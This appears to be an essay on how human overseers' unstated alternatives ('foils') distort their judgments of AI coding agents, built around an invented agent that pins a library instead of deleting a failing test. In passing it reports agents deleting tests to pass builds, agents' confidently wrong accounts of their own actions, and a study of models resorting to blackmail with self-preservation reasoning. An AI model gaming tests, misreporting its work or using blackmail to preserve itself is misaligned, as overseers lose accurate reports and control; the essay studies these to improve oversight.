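# Mismatched implicit foils between human overseers and the AI models they supervise

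## Why-questions and the alternatives they leave unsaid

Overseers, the people who check, grade, approve or investigate what AI models do, often need to know why a model did something. When an overseer asks why a model ran a certain command, they usually mean why it ran that command rather than the one they expected, but they leave the alternative unsaid. Philosophers and psychologists have studied these unstated alternatives for decades, mostly in questions that people ask about each other. AI models add a complication because a model may have chosen its action from options quite unlike the one the overseer has in mind. An overseer who misses this can misread what the model values, blame or approve of it for bad reasons, and wrongly predict what it will do next.

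In the stock illustration, a reporter supposedly asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied, "Because that's where the money is." *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) points out that this explains why he robbed banks rather than other places. The reporter wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone, but "Why do you rob banks?" can mean either.

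Willie Sutton never said he robbed banks "because that's where the money is." Banking Exchange's *The unexpurgated search for Willie Sutton* recounts that he disowned the line in a 1976 memoir and credited it to a reporter with a story to fill out. His own answer was "Because I enjoyed it," and he described the money as only the chips. That answers what the reporter would have meant, which is why he robbed banks rather than not robbing at all.

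### Facts, foils and contrast classes

The philosopher Peter Lipton supplied the usual vocabulary. In the question "why P rather than Q?", P is the *fact*, the thing that happened, which the asker wants explained. Q is the *foil*, the alternative with which the asker contrasts it. A foil is *implicit* when the asker has it in mind but does not state it. A *contrastive explanation* explains why the fact occurred rather than the foil.

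*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of work on explanation across philosophy and the social sciences, adopts these terms for AI and shows that a single question can have several foils. Someone who asks why Elizabeth opened the door may mean rather than leave it closed, rather than open the window, or rather than let Michael open it. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would have been a reason for that too.

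Miller reports that most writers on the subject think every why-question has a foil, even if it is unstated. Van Bouwel and Weber, two philosophers he discusses, disagree. They think some people are simply curious about how a thing came to be, have no alternative outcome in mind, and want the unbroken causal chain. This seems right, but it doesn't apply to most of the cases that matter for oversight, because people tend to ask why when something surprises them, which means they had expected something else.

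Bas van Fraassen gave the idea a more exact form. A why-question, according to Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, consists of three things:

Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩

Pₖ is the topic, another name for the fact. X is the *contrast class*, a set of propositions {P₁, …, Pₖ, …} that includes the topic and its alternatives. The foils are all the members of X except Pₖ. R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason counts, such as a motive, an earlier event, or a function. The words of the question give us the topic, but we have to infer X and R from context. Someone may ask why Adam ate the apple rather than the pear, and learn that Eve offered him an apple. Someone else may want to know his motive for eating it rather than refusing.

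On van Fraassen's account, anyone who asks a why-question assumes that the topic is true, that everything else in the contrast class is false, and that some relevant reason is true. He does not require that the agent could have brought the alternatives about. An overseer can therefore ask a well-formed question about a foil that was never open to the model.

Van Fraassen holds that a good answer should favour the topic over the rest of the contrast class, which it can do even while making the topic less likely. In his schematic example, the topic and its nine alternatives each start with a probability of 0.099. Given the answer, the topic falls to 0.090 and the alternatives fall to almost zero. The topic is now much more likely than the alternatives, which is what the asker wanted explained.

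Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that to explain why P rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. If last year was wet, a drought this year explains why India had a famine this year rather than last year, but it does not explain why India rather than another country with the same drought had a famine. To explain that, we must cite something the other country had and India lacked, such as food reserves.

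Lipton thinks the choice of foil matters even when the fact rules the foil out. Only one runner can win a race, so Johnson's victory rules out a victory by Christie or Williams. If Johnson runs unusually well at altitude and Christie does not, the altitude explains why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why he won rather than Williams, who is also an altitude specialist.

Lipton acknowledges that his account is unfinished. He does not define what counts as a counterpart, and he allows that real cases seldom involve a single difference. But he makes a good case for stating the alternative. Suppose a car belches black smoke and its owner is given a complete explanation of the smoke. Many of the causes also keep the engine running, and removing one of those would only stop the engine. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking *rather than running normally*.

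"Not P" makes a weak foil because it covers many alternatives. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) pairs the question of why a vehicle drove down road A with the foil that it did not, then interprets that foil as taking a different route. This interpretation narrows the foil considerably. A vehicle can fail to drive down road A by parking, turning back, or taking any of a dozen other roads, and each alternative calls for its own answer.

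### The pinned library

In an invented case, an overseer tells a coding agent, an AI model that edits files and runs commands on its own, to get a broken build passing. A build is the automatic process that assembles a program and runs its tests. The build broke when a new version came out of a library, a package of ready-made code that the program uses, and one test now fails. The agent *pins* the library, setting the project to keep using the old version, and the build passes.

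The overseer reads the change and wonders why the agent did not rewrite the code that uses the library to suit the new version. The agent looks careless to the overseer, because a conscientious engineer would have done that. A pinned library misses later fixes, and somebody will have to deal with it eventually.

But the agent had no permission to edit the calling code. Its *choice set*, the options we take it to have chosen from, was therefore to pin the version or delete the failing test. Deleting the test would also have made the build pass, but it would have hidden the fault. Pinning the version looks careless compared with rewriting the calling code, but careful compared with deleting the test.

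Under Lipton's test, the two contrasts have different explanations. The missing permission explains why the agent chose pinning over rewriting, but not why it chose pinning over deleting the test. To explain that, we would have to look at the agent's instructions or its training. Suppose the agent offers a *self-explanation*, its own account in words of why it acted, and says that pinning keeps the test suite intact. This is a fine answer to the question about deleting the test. But to an overseer who is thinking about the rewrite, it will seem to answer a different question, as Willie Sutton's reply did.

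### Different outputs and different inputs

The rewrite is a foil because it is a different action from the one the agent took. We could also change the input, for example by giving the agent the same task with permission to edit the calling code, and ask what it would then have done. The changed input is called an *input counterfactual*. In Miller's causal terms, a foil is an alternative to the event, whereas the counterfactuals we use to test for causes are alternatives to the cause.

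Researchers in explainable AI, the field that builds explanations of what AI systems do, often conflate contrastive and counterfactual explanations, a practice *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) criticizes. *ReasonX* (2026) adds to the confusion by using "contrastive explanation" for a data instance similar to the original but with a different predicted outcome, which most of the field calls a counterfactual explanation. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of surveys, distinguishes the two by the question each answers, "Why x and not y?" for contrastive explanations and "What if?" for counterfactual ones.

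Confusing the foil with the input change that would produce it may do little harm with a simple classifier. If a bank's model can only approve or refuse a loan, a refused applicant who asks why has one obvious foil, approval, and only the input change is left to find. A coding agent could have done many different things, so the foil itself is uncertain. Studies of changed inputs, whatever they are called, do not show which foil a person had in mind.

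Still, the two ideas are connected. *Different Senses of "Contrastive Explanation"* (2022) gives the example of a philosopher asking why a friend bought a house when the philosopher did not. The friend's job gave her enough money, which explains the difference. She also has black shoes while the philosopher has red ones, but that explains nothing, because red shoes would not have stopped her from buying the house. A difference explains a contrast only if changing it would have changed the outcome. So a good answer to "why P rather than Q?" identifies the change in input that would have produced Q.

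In the case of the pinned library, this gives the overseer a way to test the explanation. If the agent did not rewrite the code because it lacked permission, then it should rewrite the code once it has permission. If the overseer grants the permission, runs the task again and gets another pinned library, the explanation was wrong, or at least incomplete. But some of what makes the difference may lie in the model's training, which the overseer can't change by editing the prompt or the permissions.

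A program that keeps an explicit list of its options can handle even an unstated foil. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes agents whose programmers lay out goals and plans as a tree. One agent, whose goal is to get coffee, fetches its own staff card to get into the kitchen. It gives six reasons when asked simply why it did this, but only two when asked why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, namely that it had its own card and that it prefers using that one. If the person leaves the foil out, the program works out an answer for every valid foil and combines the answers.

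Winikoff informally describes a valid foil as something the agent could have done instead of the fact but did not. His formal definition is looser and requires only that the fact and foil branch from the same choice in the tree. It therefore allows options that circumstances had blocked, which is useful because the agent can then name the obstacle. For example, the agent can explain that it didn't get coffee from Ann's office because Ann was out. The overseer of the pinned library needs this kind of answer, but nobody has such a tree for a large language model.

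### Where foils enter an overseer's work

Overseers' everyday work involves foils, whether they are grading outputs, approving actions, reading what models write as they work, or investigating failures.

A grader scores an output by comparing it with the answer they would have preferred. Many grading schemes show two outputs side by side, which makes one foil explicit, but the grader may privately compare both with a third answer.

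When an agent asks for approval, the alternative is whatever will happen if the overseer says no. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests from coding agents. The practitioners' decisions depended on the scope and risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. The researchers recommend that permission systems distinguish rejecting a single action from rejecting an entire approach. A bare refusal is ambiguous, much like a bare "why?". An overseer who refuses the pin may want the rewrite, but an agent that cannot do the rewrite may conclude that it should delete the test.

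*Reasoning text*, which a model writes step by step before its answer (also called chain of thought), is the natural place to look for options that the model set aside, but overseers may not look there. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 and found that they rarely monitored agents while the agents worked, and then only with a quick glance. One developer estimated that about 10 per cent of the agent's accounts of its own actions were wrong, though all were stated confidently. The developers did ask their agents why-questions while planning. "Why do you think we need two classes?" at least hints at a foil, presumably one class, but "Why do you lay out folders this way?" could have any number of foils. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, and habits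 may have changed since the interviews.

For someone investigating a failure, the foil is the run that would have succeeded. The full log of a failed run is a bit like the deity's complete explanation of the smoking car in that it includes everything, even a great deal that went right. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) describes a system that turns such logs into structured explanations, and reports that these outperformed explanations from general-purpose language models.

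None of these studies recorded which foils people had in mind. They show where a wrong foil could do damage, but not how often it does.

### The argument

The worry about the pinned library generalises. It helps to set the argument out in steps, because they need quite different kinds of evidence.

1. A person's judgment of an action depends on an alternative that the person imagines.
2. By default, people imagine alternatives that follow human norms and expectations.
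3. A *model's alternatives*, the options that it weighed, arise in another way.
4. So the overseer's implicit foil often differs from the model's alternatives. Call this difference *foil mismatch*.
5. Foil mismatch shifts the overseer's judgments.

Conclusion: foil mismatch distorts some oversight judgments.

No study appears to have measured foil mismatch directly in people overseeing current models, so the case must rest on related evidence. The first two premises are about human psychology and can be supported by experiments. Besch and Gerstenberg, for example, found that people guess an asker's foil mainly from what they think could have happened instead. The third premise depends on what it means to say that a model "weighed" an option, which is far from clear.

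The fourth step is less secure than it looks, because two processes can work differently and still arrive at the same options. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so a coding agent may usually consider much the same options as an engineer would. We have to measure how often the two sets of options differ, because we cannot infer it from premises 2 and 3. A difference also does not always matter, since some actions, such as wiping a customer database, look bad compared with almost any foil.

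Comparing an agent's work with an option it didn't consider or couldn't choose does not always distort the overseer's judgment. We sometimes fault people for options they never considered, such as a driver who changes lanes without thinking to check the mirror. Similarly, an overseer might say that the project should not depend on an old library, even if the agent wasn't allowed to rewrite the code that uses it. This judges the result against the rewrite, so the agent's lack of permission doesn't undermine it. But the overseer would be wrong to conclude that the agent *preferred* a quick fix to a proper one, because the proper one was never available to it.

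## What alternatives people imagine when they judge an action

Experiments support the first premise, that a person's judgment of an action depends on an imagined alternative. Byrne (2026), in *Imaginative Thought*, a review of research on how people imagine things turning out differently, describes a study about a runner with a minor ankle injury. The runner takes a legal painkiller, which tires her, and she loses her race by milliseconds. The story had two versions, which differed only in the side effects of another painkiller. Participants gave the painkiller she took a strong causal role when they knew the other one would not have tired her, and a weaker role when it would have tired her just as much.

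Imagining different circumstances can also shift moral judgments. Byrne and her colleagues asked people how acceptable it was for an airline passenger to demand that the crew move a Muslim passenger away from him. Participants typically rated actions like this at about 5 to 10 out of 100. They then imagined circumstances in which the behaviour would be acceptable, with some participants taking only 20 seconds, and their ratings rose to about 45 to 50. People who only named the behaviour, for example as racism, did not change their ratings.

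Participants in the second study imagined different circumstances rather than a different action, which is closer to an input counterfactual than to a foil. But overseers can do this too. An overseer who assumes without checking that the agent lacked permission to edit the calling code may excuse an agent that had permission.

In both studies the experimenters either supplied the alternative or asked for one, but people seldom state alternatives unprompted. When participants wrote diary entries about fictional events, they wrote far more sentences like "I didn't make new friends because I didn't go to my neighbour's party" than sentences about what would have happened if they had gone. An explanation with "because" in it can still have an implicit foil, so this doesn't refute the premise. But researchers have to draw the alternative out, and their results depend on how they do it.

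### Norm theory

The second premise is that the alternatives people imagine by default follow human norms and expectations. In *Norm Theory*, the classic account of where such alternatives come from, the psychologists Kahneman and Miller (1986) argued that people often judge an event against alternatives it brings to mind afterwards, rather than against expectations they formed beforehand. People retrieve some of these alternatives from memory and construct others on the spot. The event seems abnormal if alternatives to it come to mind easily, and normal if it mostly reminds people of similar events.

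In one of their examples, an observer knows that Marty loved his aunt and tends to show his feelings. The observer may be surprised when Marty does not cry at her funeral, even if Marty rarely cries and nobody else there is crying. The surprise comes from comparing the real Marty with an imagined Marty who cries, rather than from how often he has cried before.

Their model makes this more exact. An event activates a set of examples, some more strongly than others. For any attribute of the event, we add up the activation behind each possible value to get that value's availability, A. The normality of a value v is its availability divided by that of the most available value:

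N(v) = A(v) / max A

Normality therefore runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the attribute is how somebody fixed a broken build, and rewriting the calling code is twice as available to an overseer as pinning the library. If no other fix is more available than rewriting, rewriting has a normality of 1 and pinning has 0.5. Pinning would look more normal to an overseer who had spent the morning reviewing pinned libraries.

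That overseer need not have predicted another pin. Kahneman and Miller describe a diner who sees someone at the next table taste the soup and wince. If a second guest then tastes the soup and stifles a cry, the diner may not have expected it, but he is not surprised because it reminds him of the first guest's reaction.

On this theory, the alternatives people imagine keep the event's *immutable* features, the ones they hold fixed, and differ only in its *mutable* ones. Much of foil mismatch could come from differences in which features are treated as mutable. An overseer who treats the agent's permissions as immutable and varies its actions will imagine the agent choosing another fix, while one who treats the permissions as mutable will imagine a different set-up and may blame whoever configured the agent.

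A norm in this sense can reflect what usually happens or what ought to happen. It doesn't have to be about humans, since the examples come from whatever the person remembers or can imagine. Someone who has reviewed colleagues' code for ten years and agents' code for six months will have mostly human examples, but that could change.

Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, applies the same idea to why-questions. He argues that people compare an event with the normal case unless the question indicates a different comparison. For example, a train would not have crashed if it had been going slower, if it had been lighter, or if a rail had not been bent. People name the bent rail as the cause because their foil is the normal journey, in which the train has the same speed and load but does not crash.

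### What people undo

Researchers often study imagined alternatives by telling a story with a bad ending and asking people to complete a sentence that begins "if only". People's answers are surprisingly alike. Byrne lists several regularities:

- People change exceptional events into normal ones.
- They change events that someone could control more often than events that nobody could.
- They often change actions more than failures to act.
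- In a chain of causes they tend to change the first, but in a series of unrelated events they tend to change a recent one.

*The Bidirectional Relation Between Counterfactual Thinking and Closeness, Controllability, and Exceptionality* (Xie and Beck, 2022) describes the classic stories behind the first two. In one, several things delay a man on his way home, including a drink and a flock of sheep blocking the road, and he arrives to find that his wife has just died of a heart attack. When readers imagine a different outcome, they mostly undo the drink. In the other story, a driver has an accident after leaving work. In one version he left at his usual time but took an unusual route, and in another he took his usual route but left at an unusual time. Readers tend to undo whichever was unusual.

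*Norm Theory* also predicted that people would associate more regret with a bad outcome if it followed unusual behaviour. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) reports a successful replication of this exceptionality effect in two preregistered studies with 684 participants in total.

Most of these regularities would lead an overseer to imagine the agent not pinning the library. Pinning it was an action, seems to have been under the agent's control, and was unusual if engineers normally rewrite the code. But the tendency to undo the first event in a causal chain would lead the overseer to imagine that the new version had not been released.

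Imagined alternatives also affect people who hear about them. Xie and Beck found that participants who learned that a character had been thinking about what might have been were more likely to infer that the character had experienced a controllable event (49 participants) or an exceptional one (120 participants). If an overseer's colleagues reason the same way, hearing the overseer say "if only the agent had rewritten the calling code" may lead them to assume that it could have.

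The factor people change when they think "if only" is not always the one they give when they explain why something happened. Byrne discusses a story in which a drunk driver hits a man who is driving home by an unusual route. People say that the accident would not have happened if the man had taken his regular route, but they name the drunk driver as the cause.

The difference is clearer in another story, in which a woman can win chocolates by doing a multiplication in her head in 30 seconds. She chooses between two sealed envelopes, one containing an easy problem and the other a hard one. She picks the hard one and fails. Participants who completed "it wouldn't have happened if" mostly said "she had chosen the other envelope". Participants who completed "it happened because" mentioned the time limit, the lack of pen and paper, or her arithmetic. They named things outside her control as often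 as things within it.

According to Byrne, people start from the same set of possibilities but select from it differently. When they say how things could have gone otherwise, they pick whatever they can most easily replace, and a second envelope is an obvious replacement for the first. When they explain what did happen, they look for a strong cause that goes along with the outcome. Hilton is more confident that the two selections coincide, and cites a 1989 study by Wells and Gavanski in which people tended to see the conditions they would most readily undo as causes. The envelope story is a reason for caution, since what a person would undo is some evidence of the foil behind their why-question but may not be the foil itself.

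### Which options come to mind

When someone chooses between two envelopes, the obvious alternative to one is the other, but most situations offer many more possibilities. TheScienceBreaker's *By default people treat immoral actions as impossible* gives the example of a car that breaks down on the way to the airport. We immediately think of phoning a friend, hailing a taxi or finding public transport. We could also sell the car in exchange for a ride, hijack a passing car or try to levitate, but we do not normally think of these.

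Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, reviewed research across the cognitive sciences and concluded that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable. They suggest that this bias exists mainly because it helps people make decisions, and that it carries over to other kinds of thinking. But a generally valuable action may be unavailable in a particular situation, as rewriting the calling code was for the agent.

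Experiments on simpler quantities suggest a similar mixture of what people think is likely and what they think is good. *What Comes to Mind?* tested for this by asking people for the first number they thought of for quantities such as the hours of television a person could watch in a day. Its subtitle describes what comes to mind as a mix of the two.

Flores-Kanter (2020), in *How We Know What Not To Think*, a commentary on the review by Phillips and colleagues, argues that the account should include a role for emotion. Nautilus reports that Tracey Mills and Jonathan Phillips ran seven experiments in which more than 2,000 people thought of examples from categories such as zoo animals, kitchen appliances and vegetables. The examples that came to mind were not simply the ones people encountered often or liked.

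Besch and Gerstenberg also discuss two lines of work that bear more closely on foils. Kominsky and Phillips (2019) argue that when people explain something, they favour alternatives that conform to norms over equally possible ones that violate them. The explanation is then about how to restore what should have happened. Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) found that in open-ended decision problems, the first options people generate are similar in meaning and high in value, while later ones are less similar and worse.

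This is probably the best evidence for the second premise, and it suggests a particular kind of foil mismatch. Deleting the failing test is a bad option and breaks a norm of good engineering, so it should come to an overseer's mind late or not at all, even though it was one of the agent's two options. The overseer would compare the pin with something better and not notice that the agent had passed over something worse. According to norm theory, an overseer who had often caught agents deleting tests would think of deletion, because the pin would remind them of those cases.

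### Guessing the foil behind a "why"

Besch and Gerstenberg tested how people interpret why-questions when the foil is missing. They recruited 200 people in the United States online and showed each of them 15 vignettes, which were five scenarios in three versions each. In one scenario, Sally opens a window. In one version of it, only Frank wants cooler air, the air conditioning works better than the window, and the air outside is hotter than the air inside. The other versions change who wants cooler air or which remedy works better.

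The researchers divided the participants into four groups of about 50. One group read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose what the asker meant: why Sally instead of Frank, why open the window instead of not opening it, or why the window instead of the air conditioning. The researchers told this group to assume that the asker knew as much about the scenario as the participants did. The other three groups did not see the why-question. Each answered a different question by picking from the three matching events, such as Frank opening the window.

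| What the group judged | Question | Correlation with foil choice | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior expectation | What could happen next? | .58 | 33% |
| Closeness | What is closest to what happened? | .62 | 37% |
| Hindsight expectation | What could have happened instead? | .82 | 67% |

Each correlation covers 45 pairs of percentages, three for each of the 15 vignettes, one per option. Together, the three predictors explained 72 per cent of the variance, only slightly more than hindsight expectation alone.

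The predictors overlapped considerably, and prior and hindsight expectation correlated at .86, so the researchers caution against reading too much into the predictors' separate weights in the combined model. Ordinary regression is also awkward here because the three percentages for a vignette must add up to 100. The researchers therefore ran a second analysis on the individual choices, scoring each predictor against a baseline that treats the three options as equally likely. Hindsight expectation beat the baseline by 139 points (standard error 20) and closeness beat it by 50 (standard error 19). Prior expectation scored 104 points below the baseline (standard error 33).

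The version with hot air outside shows why hindsight might matter. Before anything happens, Frank seems the likely person to act, and opening the window seems pointless. Once people learn that Sally opened it, they may infer that she is hot too, or is doing Frank a favour. Neither explains why she chose the worse remedy, so turning on the air conditioning becomes the most likely foil. Kahneman and Miller would have predicted this, since the event itself has changed which alternatives stand out.

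Some of the .82 agreement with the foil group was to be expected, because "What could have happened instead?" is almost a request for a foil. The weaker result for prior expectation is more informative, because it suggests that asking overseers beforehand what they think the agent will do would not reliably identify their foils.

The study also differs from oversight in several ways. Participants had only three options to choose from, so nobody could name an alternative that the researchers had not thought of. They also inferred someone else's foil rather than producing their own, as a person answering a question would, whereas an overseer is usually the one asking. People may infer another person's foil from what they themselves would have found surprising, in which case the two foils would be similar, but the experiment did not test this. Finally, participants assumed that the asker knew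 everything they knew, whereas the overseer in the pinned library example goes wrong because they do not know about the agent's permissions.

In their second experiment, Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same vignettes, questions and options to four language models. They sampled 50 answers per model for each vignette and question, and the models could reply only with a letter. GPT-5.2's most common choice of foil matched people's in 10 of the 15 vignettes, and Llama-3.1-70B's matched in 12. Two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, matched in 6 and 5, about what we would expect from guessing.

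Matching the most popular answer is an easy test because it ignores how people divided among the options. The researchers also compared the full distributions using cross-entropy, where lower scores mean a closer match. Answers from one half of the human participants predicted the other half's answers with a score of 0.86. Llama-3.1-70B scored 1.65 and GPT-5.2 1.75.

People's own answers about what could have happened instead explained 67 per cent of the variance in their choices of foil. The models' own answers explained less of the variance in theirs, at 37 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 31 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B. In the analysis of individual choices, none of the three predictors beat the equal-odds baseline for any model.

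None of these models is current, and they had to answer with a single letter, without writing out their reasoning, so newer models may well do better. The experiment tested whether a model can tell what a person is asking. It did not measure which options a model weighs when it acts. A model could correctly guess that the overseer is thinking of a rewrite, even if it had considered only pinning the library or deleting the test when it acted.

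### Acting, watching and reading

*Postdecisional counterfactual thinking by actors and readers* (Girotto, Ferrante and colleagues, 2007) reports eight studies comparing how people who read about a failure and people who experienced it imagine a better outcome. Readers undid the protagonist's choice to tackle a given problem, just as people who read about the woman with the two envelopes undo her choice of envelope. Actors who had made the same choice and failed in the same way altered features of the problem rather than their choice.

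Girotto and colleagues had predicted this effect because acting and reading make different information available. A person who has just struggled with a hard sum knows a great deal about what made it hard, whereas a reader knows mainly that there were two envelopes. They found that the effect did not depend on motivation, such as a wish to blame the problem rather than oneself.

People who watch an action imagine alternatives similar to those the actor imagines. *Counterfactual thoughts about experienced, observed, and narrated events* (Pighin, Byrne and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies comparing people who read about someone choosing the harder of two tasks and failing with people who watched it happen. Readers thought about the easier task the person could have chosen. Observers thought about other ways to solve the chosen task, as did the people who had attempted it. The researchers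 suggest that doing or watching something may engage people's attention more than reading about it.

These results complicate the second premise. Researchers have found the tendency to mentally undo a person's controllable choice largely in experiments where participants read stories, and not everyone who judges an action does this by default.

These findings may also matter for how overseers work. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers rarely watched their agents closely, so many overseers learn what an agent did by reading about it afterwards. If they behave like readers of stories, they will imagine the agent choosing not to pin the library. Someone who had watched the agent try to edit the calling code and run into a permission error might instead imagine the restriction being absent. However, nobody in the studies of imagined alternatives was overseeing software, and reading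 a detailed log may be closer to watching than reading a short summary is.

The role effect can be extended to the model only by analogy, with the model in the place of the person who attempted the sum. We have no evidence that language models have a counterpart to whatever shapes the alternatives human actors imagine afterwards. Even for people, the studies show only what actors imagined after failing, not which options they had weighed when they chose.

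### Different questions or different explanations?

Actors and observers may also explain the same action differently because they are answering different questions. Social psychologists long held that people explain their own actions by the situation and other people's actions by their character. Hilton reports a 1989 study by McGill that traced this to implicit foils. People tend to talk about the roommate when asked "Why did your roommate choose chemistry?", but about chemistry when asked why they chose it themselves. They seem to compare the roommate with other students in the first case, and chemistry with other subjects in the second.

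McGill tested this by adding "in particular" to the question. When people were asked "Why did you in particular choose chemistry?", which points to a comparison with other people, the difference between actors and observers shrank considerably. That difference is a foil mismatch between two humans.

Hilton also uses implicit contrasts to sort out competing theories of explanation, which he thinks often address different questions. Several of his contrasts would fit the pinned library. An overseer might want to know why the agent pinned it rather than:

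- doing nothing of the kind;
- doing what is normal in such cases;
- taking some other particular action;
- doing what it should have done.

An overseer could move among these without noticing.

Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007), in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, question the premise that people explain their own actions by the situation and other people's by character. Malle's earlier meta-analysis of 173 studies had found an average difference of between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations, which is close to zero. The nine studies in the 2007 paper, with more than 1,300 participants and 8,000 explanations, did not find the pattern either. Only 5 per cent of those explanations mentioned a stable character trait.

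They found three other differences instead. The largest, at 0.69 standard deviations, was that actors more often gave *reasons*, the considerations on which they had decided to act, while observers more often gave background causes such as upbringing or culture. Actors' reasons also referred more often to what they believed, and observers' to what the actor wanted (0.40). Finally, observers were more likely to phrase a belief as "she thought the plants were dry", where the actor would just say "the plants were dry" (0.45).

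The second difference matters most for foils. Malle and colleagues note that reasons based on beliefs can include the options a person rejected. Observers find these reasons hard to infer because they depend on how the person saw their circumstances and choices. Desires are easier to guess. Any overseer could say "It wanted the build to pass", but that explanation would fit the pin, the rewrite and the deleted test equally well.

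Observers can explain an action more as the actor would, but this seems to take some effort. In one study, observers who had to make a stranger look good gave nearly as many reasons as actors did, but still fell short on reasons based on beliefs. That gap narrowed in only one study, and the researchers think this is because the observers both knew the actor well and wanted to present them favourably. An overseer who has read the agent's permissions but is looking for a culprit might therefore still fail to mention those permissions.

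If Malle and colleagues are right, the pattern McGill was explaining is much less general than psychologists had thought. But her result does not depend on the pattern being general, because people's explanations changed when she changed which comparison the question pointed to. Malle and colleagues add that an observer may not know enough to answer well even when the foil is clear.

### Human norms or machine norms

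All this evidence concerns how people judge other people. Overseers might compare an agent's action with what a competent engineer would have done or with what they have come to expect of coding agents, and norm theory allows for either.

Some evidence suggests that people do not simply treat an AI model as another person. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked people whether information, reassurance or emotional comfort went with various questions. For questions that implicitly sought validation, people chose reassurance or comfort 94 per cent of the time when the question was for a human and 58 per cent when it was for an AI system. For posts from a forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong, the figures were 68 and 54 per cent.

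However, the two conditions were worded differently: in the human condition participants said what the asker was "primarily seeking", while in the AI condition they imagined asking the question themselves and said what they would "primarily expect". People can want comfort from a machine without expecting to get it, so the wording may explain some of the gap. In a second task that compared the conditions more evenly, annotators judged what the author of a text wanted, with the text labelled either as a message or as a user's message to an AI. They again associated the AI with more practical help and information.

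Byrne and her colleagues gave participants a famous problem about a disease outbreak, in which most people strongly prefer one of two programmes. Among participants who had made the usual choice, about half switched when a human expert recommended the other programme, but only about a fifth to a quarter switched when an AI system recommended it.

Neither study asked people what an AI should have done instead, so neither shows which foils people would use. Studies in which people edit misclassified images or assign blame to AI systems come closer to showing this. But if people weigh the same advice differently depending on who gives it, we should not assume that overseers compare an agent's actions with what an engineer would do.

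A norm based on how machines behave would not necessarily be better. An overseer who has seen many agents delete failing tests may think of deletion first, and be reassured that this agent pinned the library instead. Here the foil fits, because the agent had also considered deletion. If an agent had never considered deleting the test, the same overseer would wrongly credit it with resisting the temptation.

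## What it means for a model to have weighed an alternative

The third premise says that a model's alternatives arise differently from the ones people imagine. To test it, we have to decide what it takes for a model to have weighed an option. Suppose someone says that the agent in the pinned library example considered deleting the failing test. They could mean any of four things:

- The agent *named* the option by mentioning it in its reasoning text.
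- The option was *probable*, so the agent would sometimes take it if we ran the same task again.
- The option was *influential*: the agent represented it internally, and that representation affected what the agent did.
- The option was *open*, meaning that the agent could have taken it, whether or not it considered doing so.

Each of these needs its own check, and an option can pass one check and fail the rest.

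### Named options

We can tell whether a model named an option by reading its reasoning text. In an example from *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), a user asks Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to play "Baby Shark", but its only tool sets the volume. The model writes in its reasoning text that the volume tool can't play music, and it tells the user that it can't play the song. It therefore named the option of calling the tool and rejected it.

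Naming an option is weak evidence that the option mattered, because a model can write sentences that don't affect what it does next. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) calls a reasoning step "true thinking" if it really affects the answer and "decorative" if it has almost no effect. The test is to change the numbers in the text slightly and see whether the answer changes.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used a test that also works on text without numbers. They removed a sentence from the model's reasoning, had the model write the rest again, and repeated this until the sentence's content stayed out. In a scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation were easy to remove, and removing them hardly changed how often the model blackmailed anyone. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. The sentences tested were mostly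 reasons and plans rather than rejected options, but we could test a sentence like "I could delete the test" in the same way.

The researchers also tried adding sentences, including ones that raised alternative options. Handwritten sentences had little effect. Sentences with the same meaning sampled from the model had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail. So naming an option can change what a model does, but researchers who paste in their own wording may miss this effect.

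The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so an option's absence from the reasoning text is weaker evidence than it used to be that the model didn't weigh it.

### Probable options

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. We can therefore run an agent on the same task many times and count how often it takes each action. If it pins the library in 70 runs out of 100 and deletes the test in the other 30, the probability of deletion was about 30%.

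Counting whole runs doesn't tell us at what point in a run the other option dropped out. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed a method that does:

1. Have the model write one answer, the base answer, and record the likeliest alternatives to each of its tokens.
2. At each position, swap in every alternative that had a probability of at least 5 per cent, up to a maximum of ten tokens.
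3. Have the model continue from each swapped token 30 times.
4. Use a second model to extract the final answer from each continuation, and track how the distribution of final answers shifts from one position to the next.

Let o(t, w) be the distribution of final answers when the model writes token w at position t. The distribution for the position as a whole weights each token by its probability, given the base answer up to that point:

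o(t) = Σ p(w | base answer before t) × o(t, w)

Suppose one token has a probability of 0.6 and always leads to answer A, while another has a probability of 0.4 and leads to A half the time and B half the time. Then o(t) gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. A token is a *forking token* if swapping it for another dramatically changes this distribution over answers.

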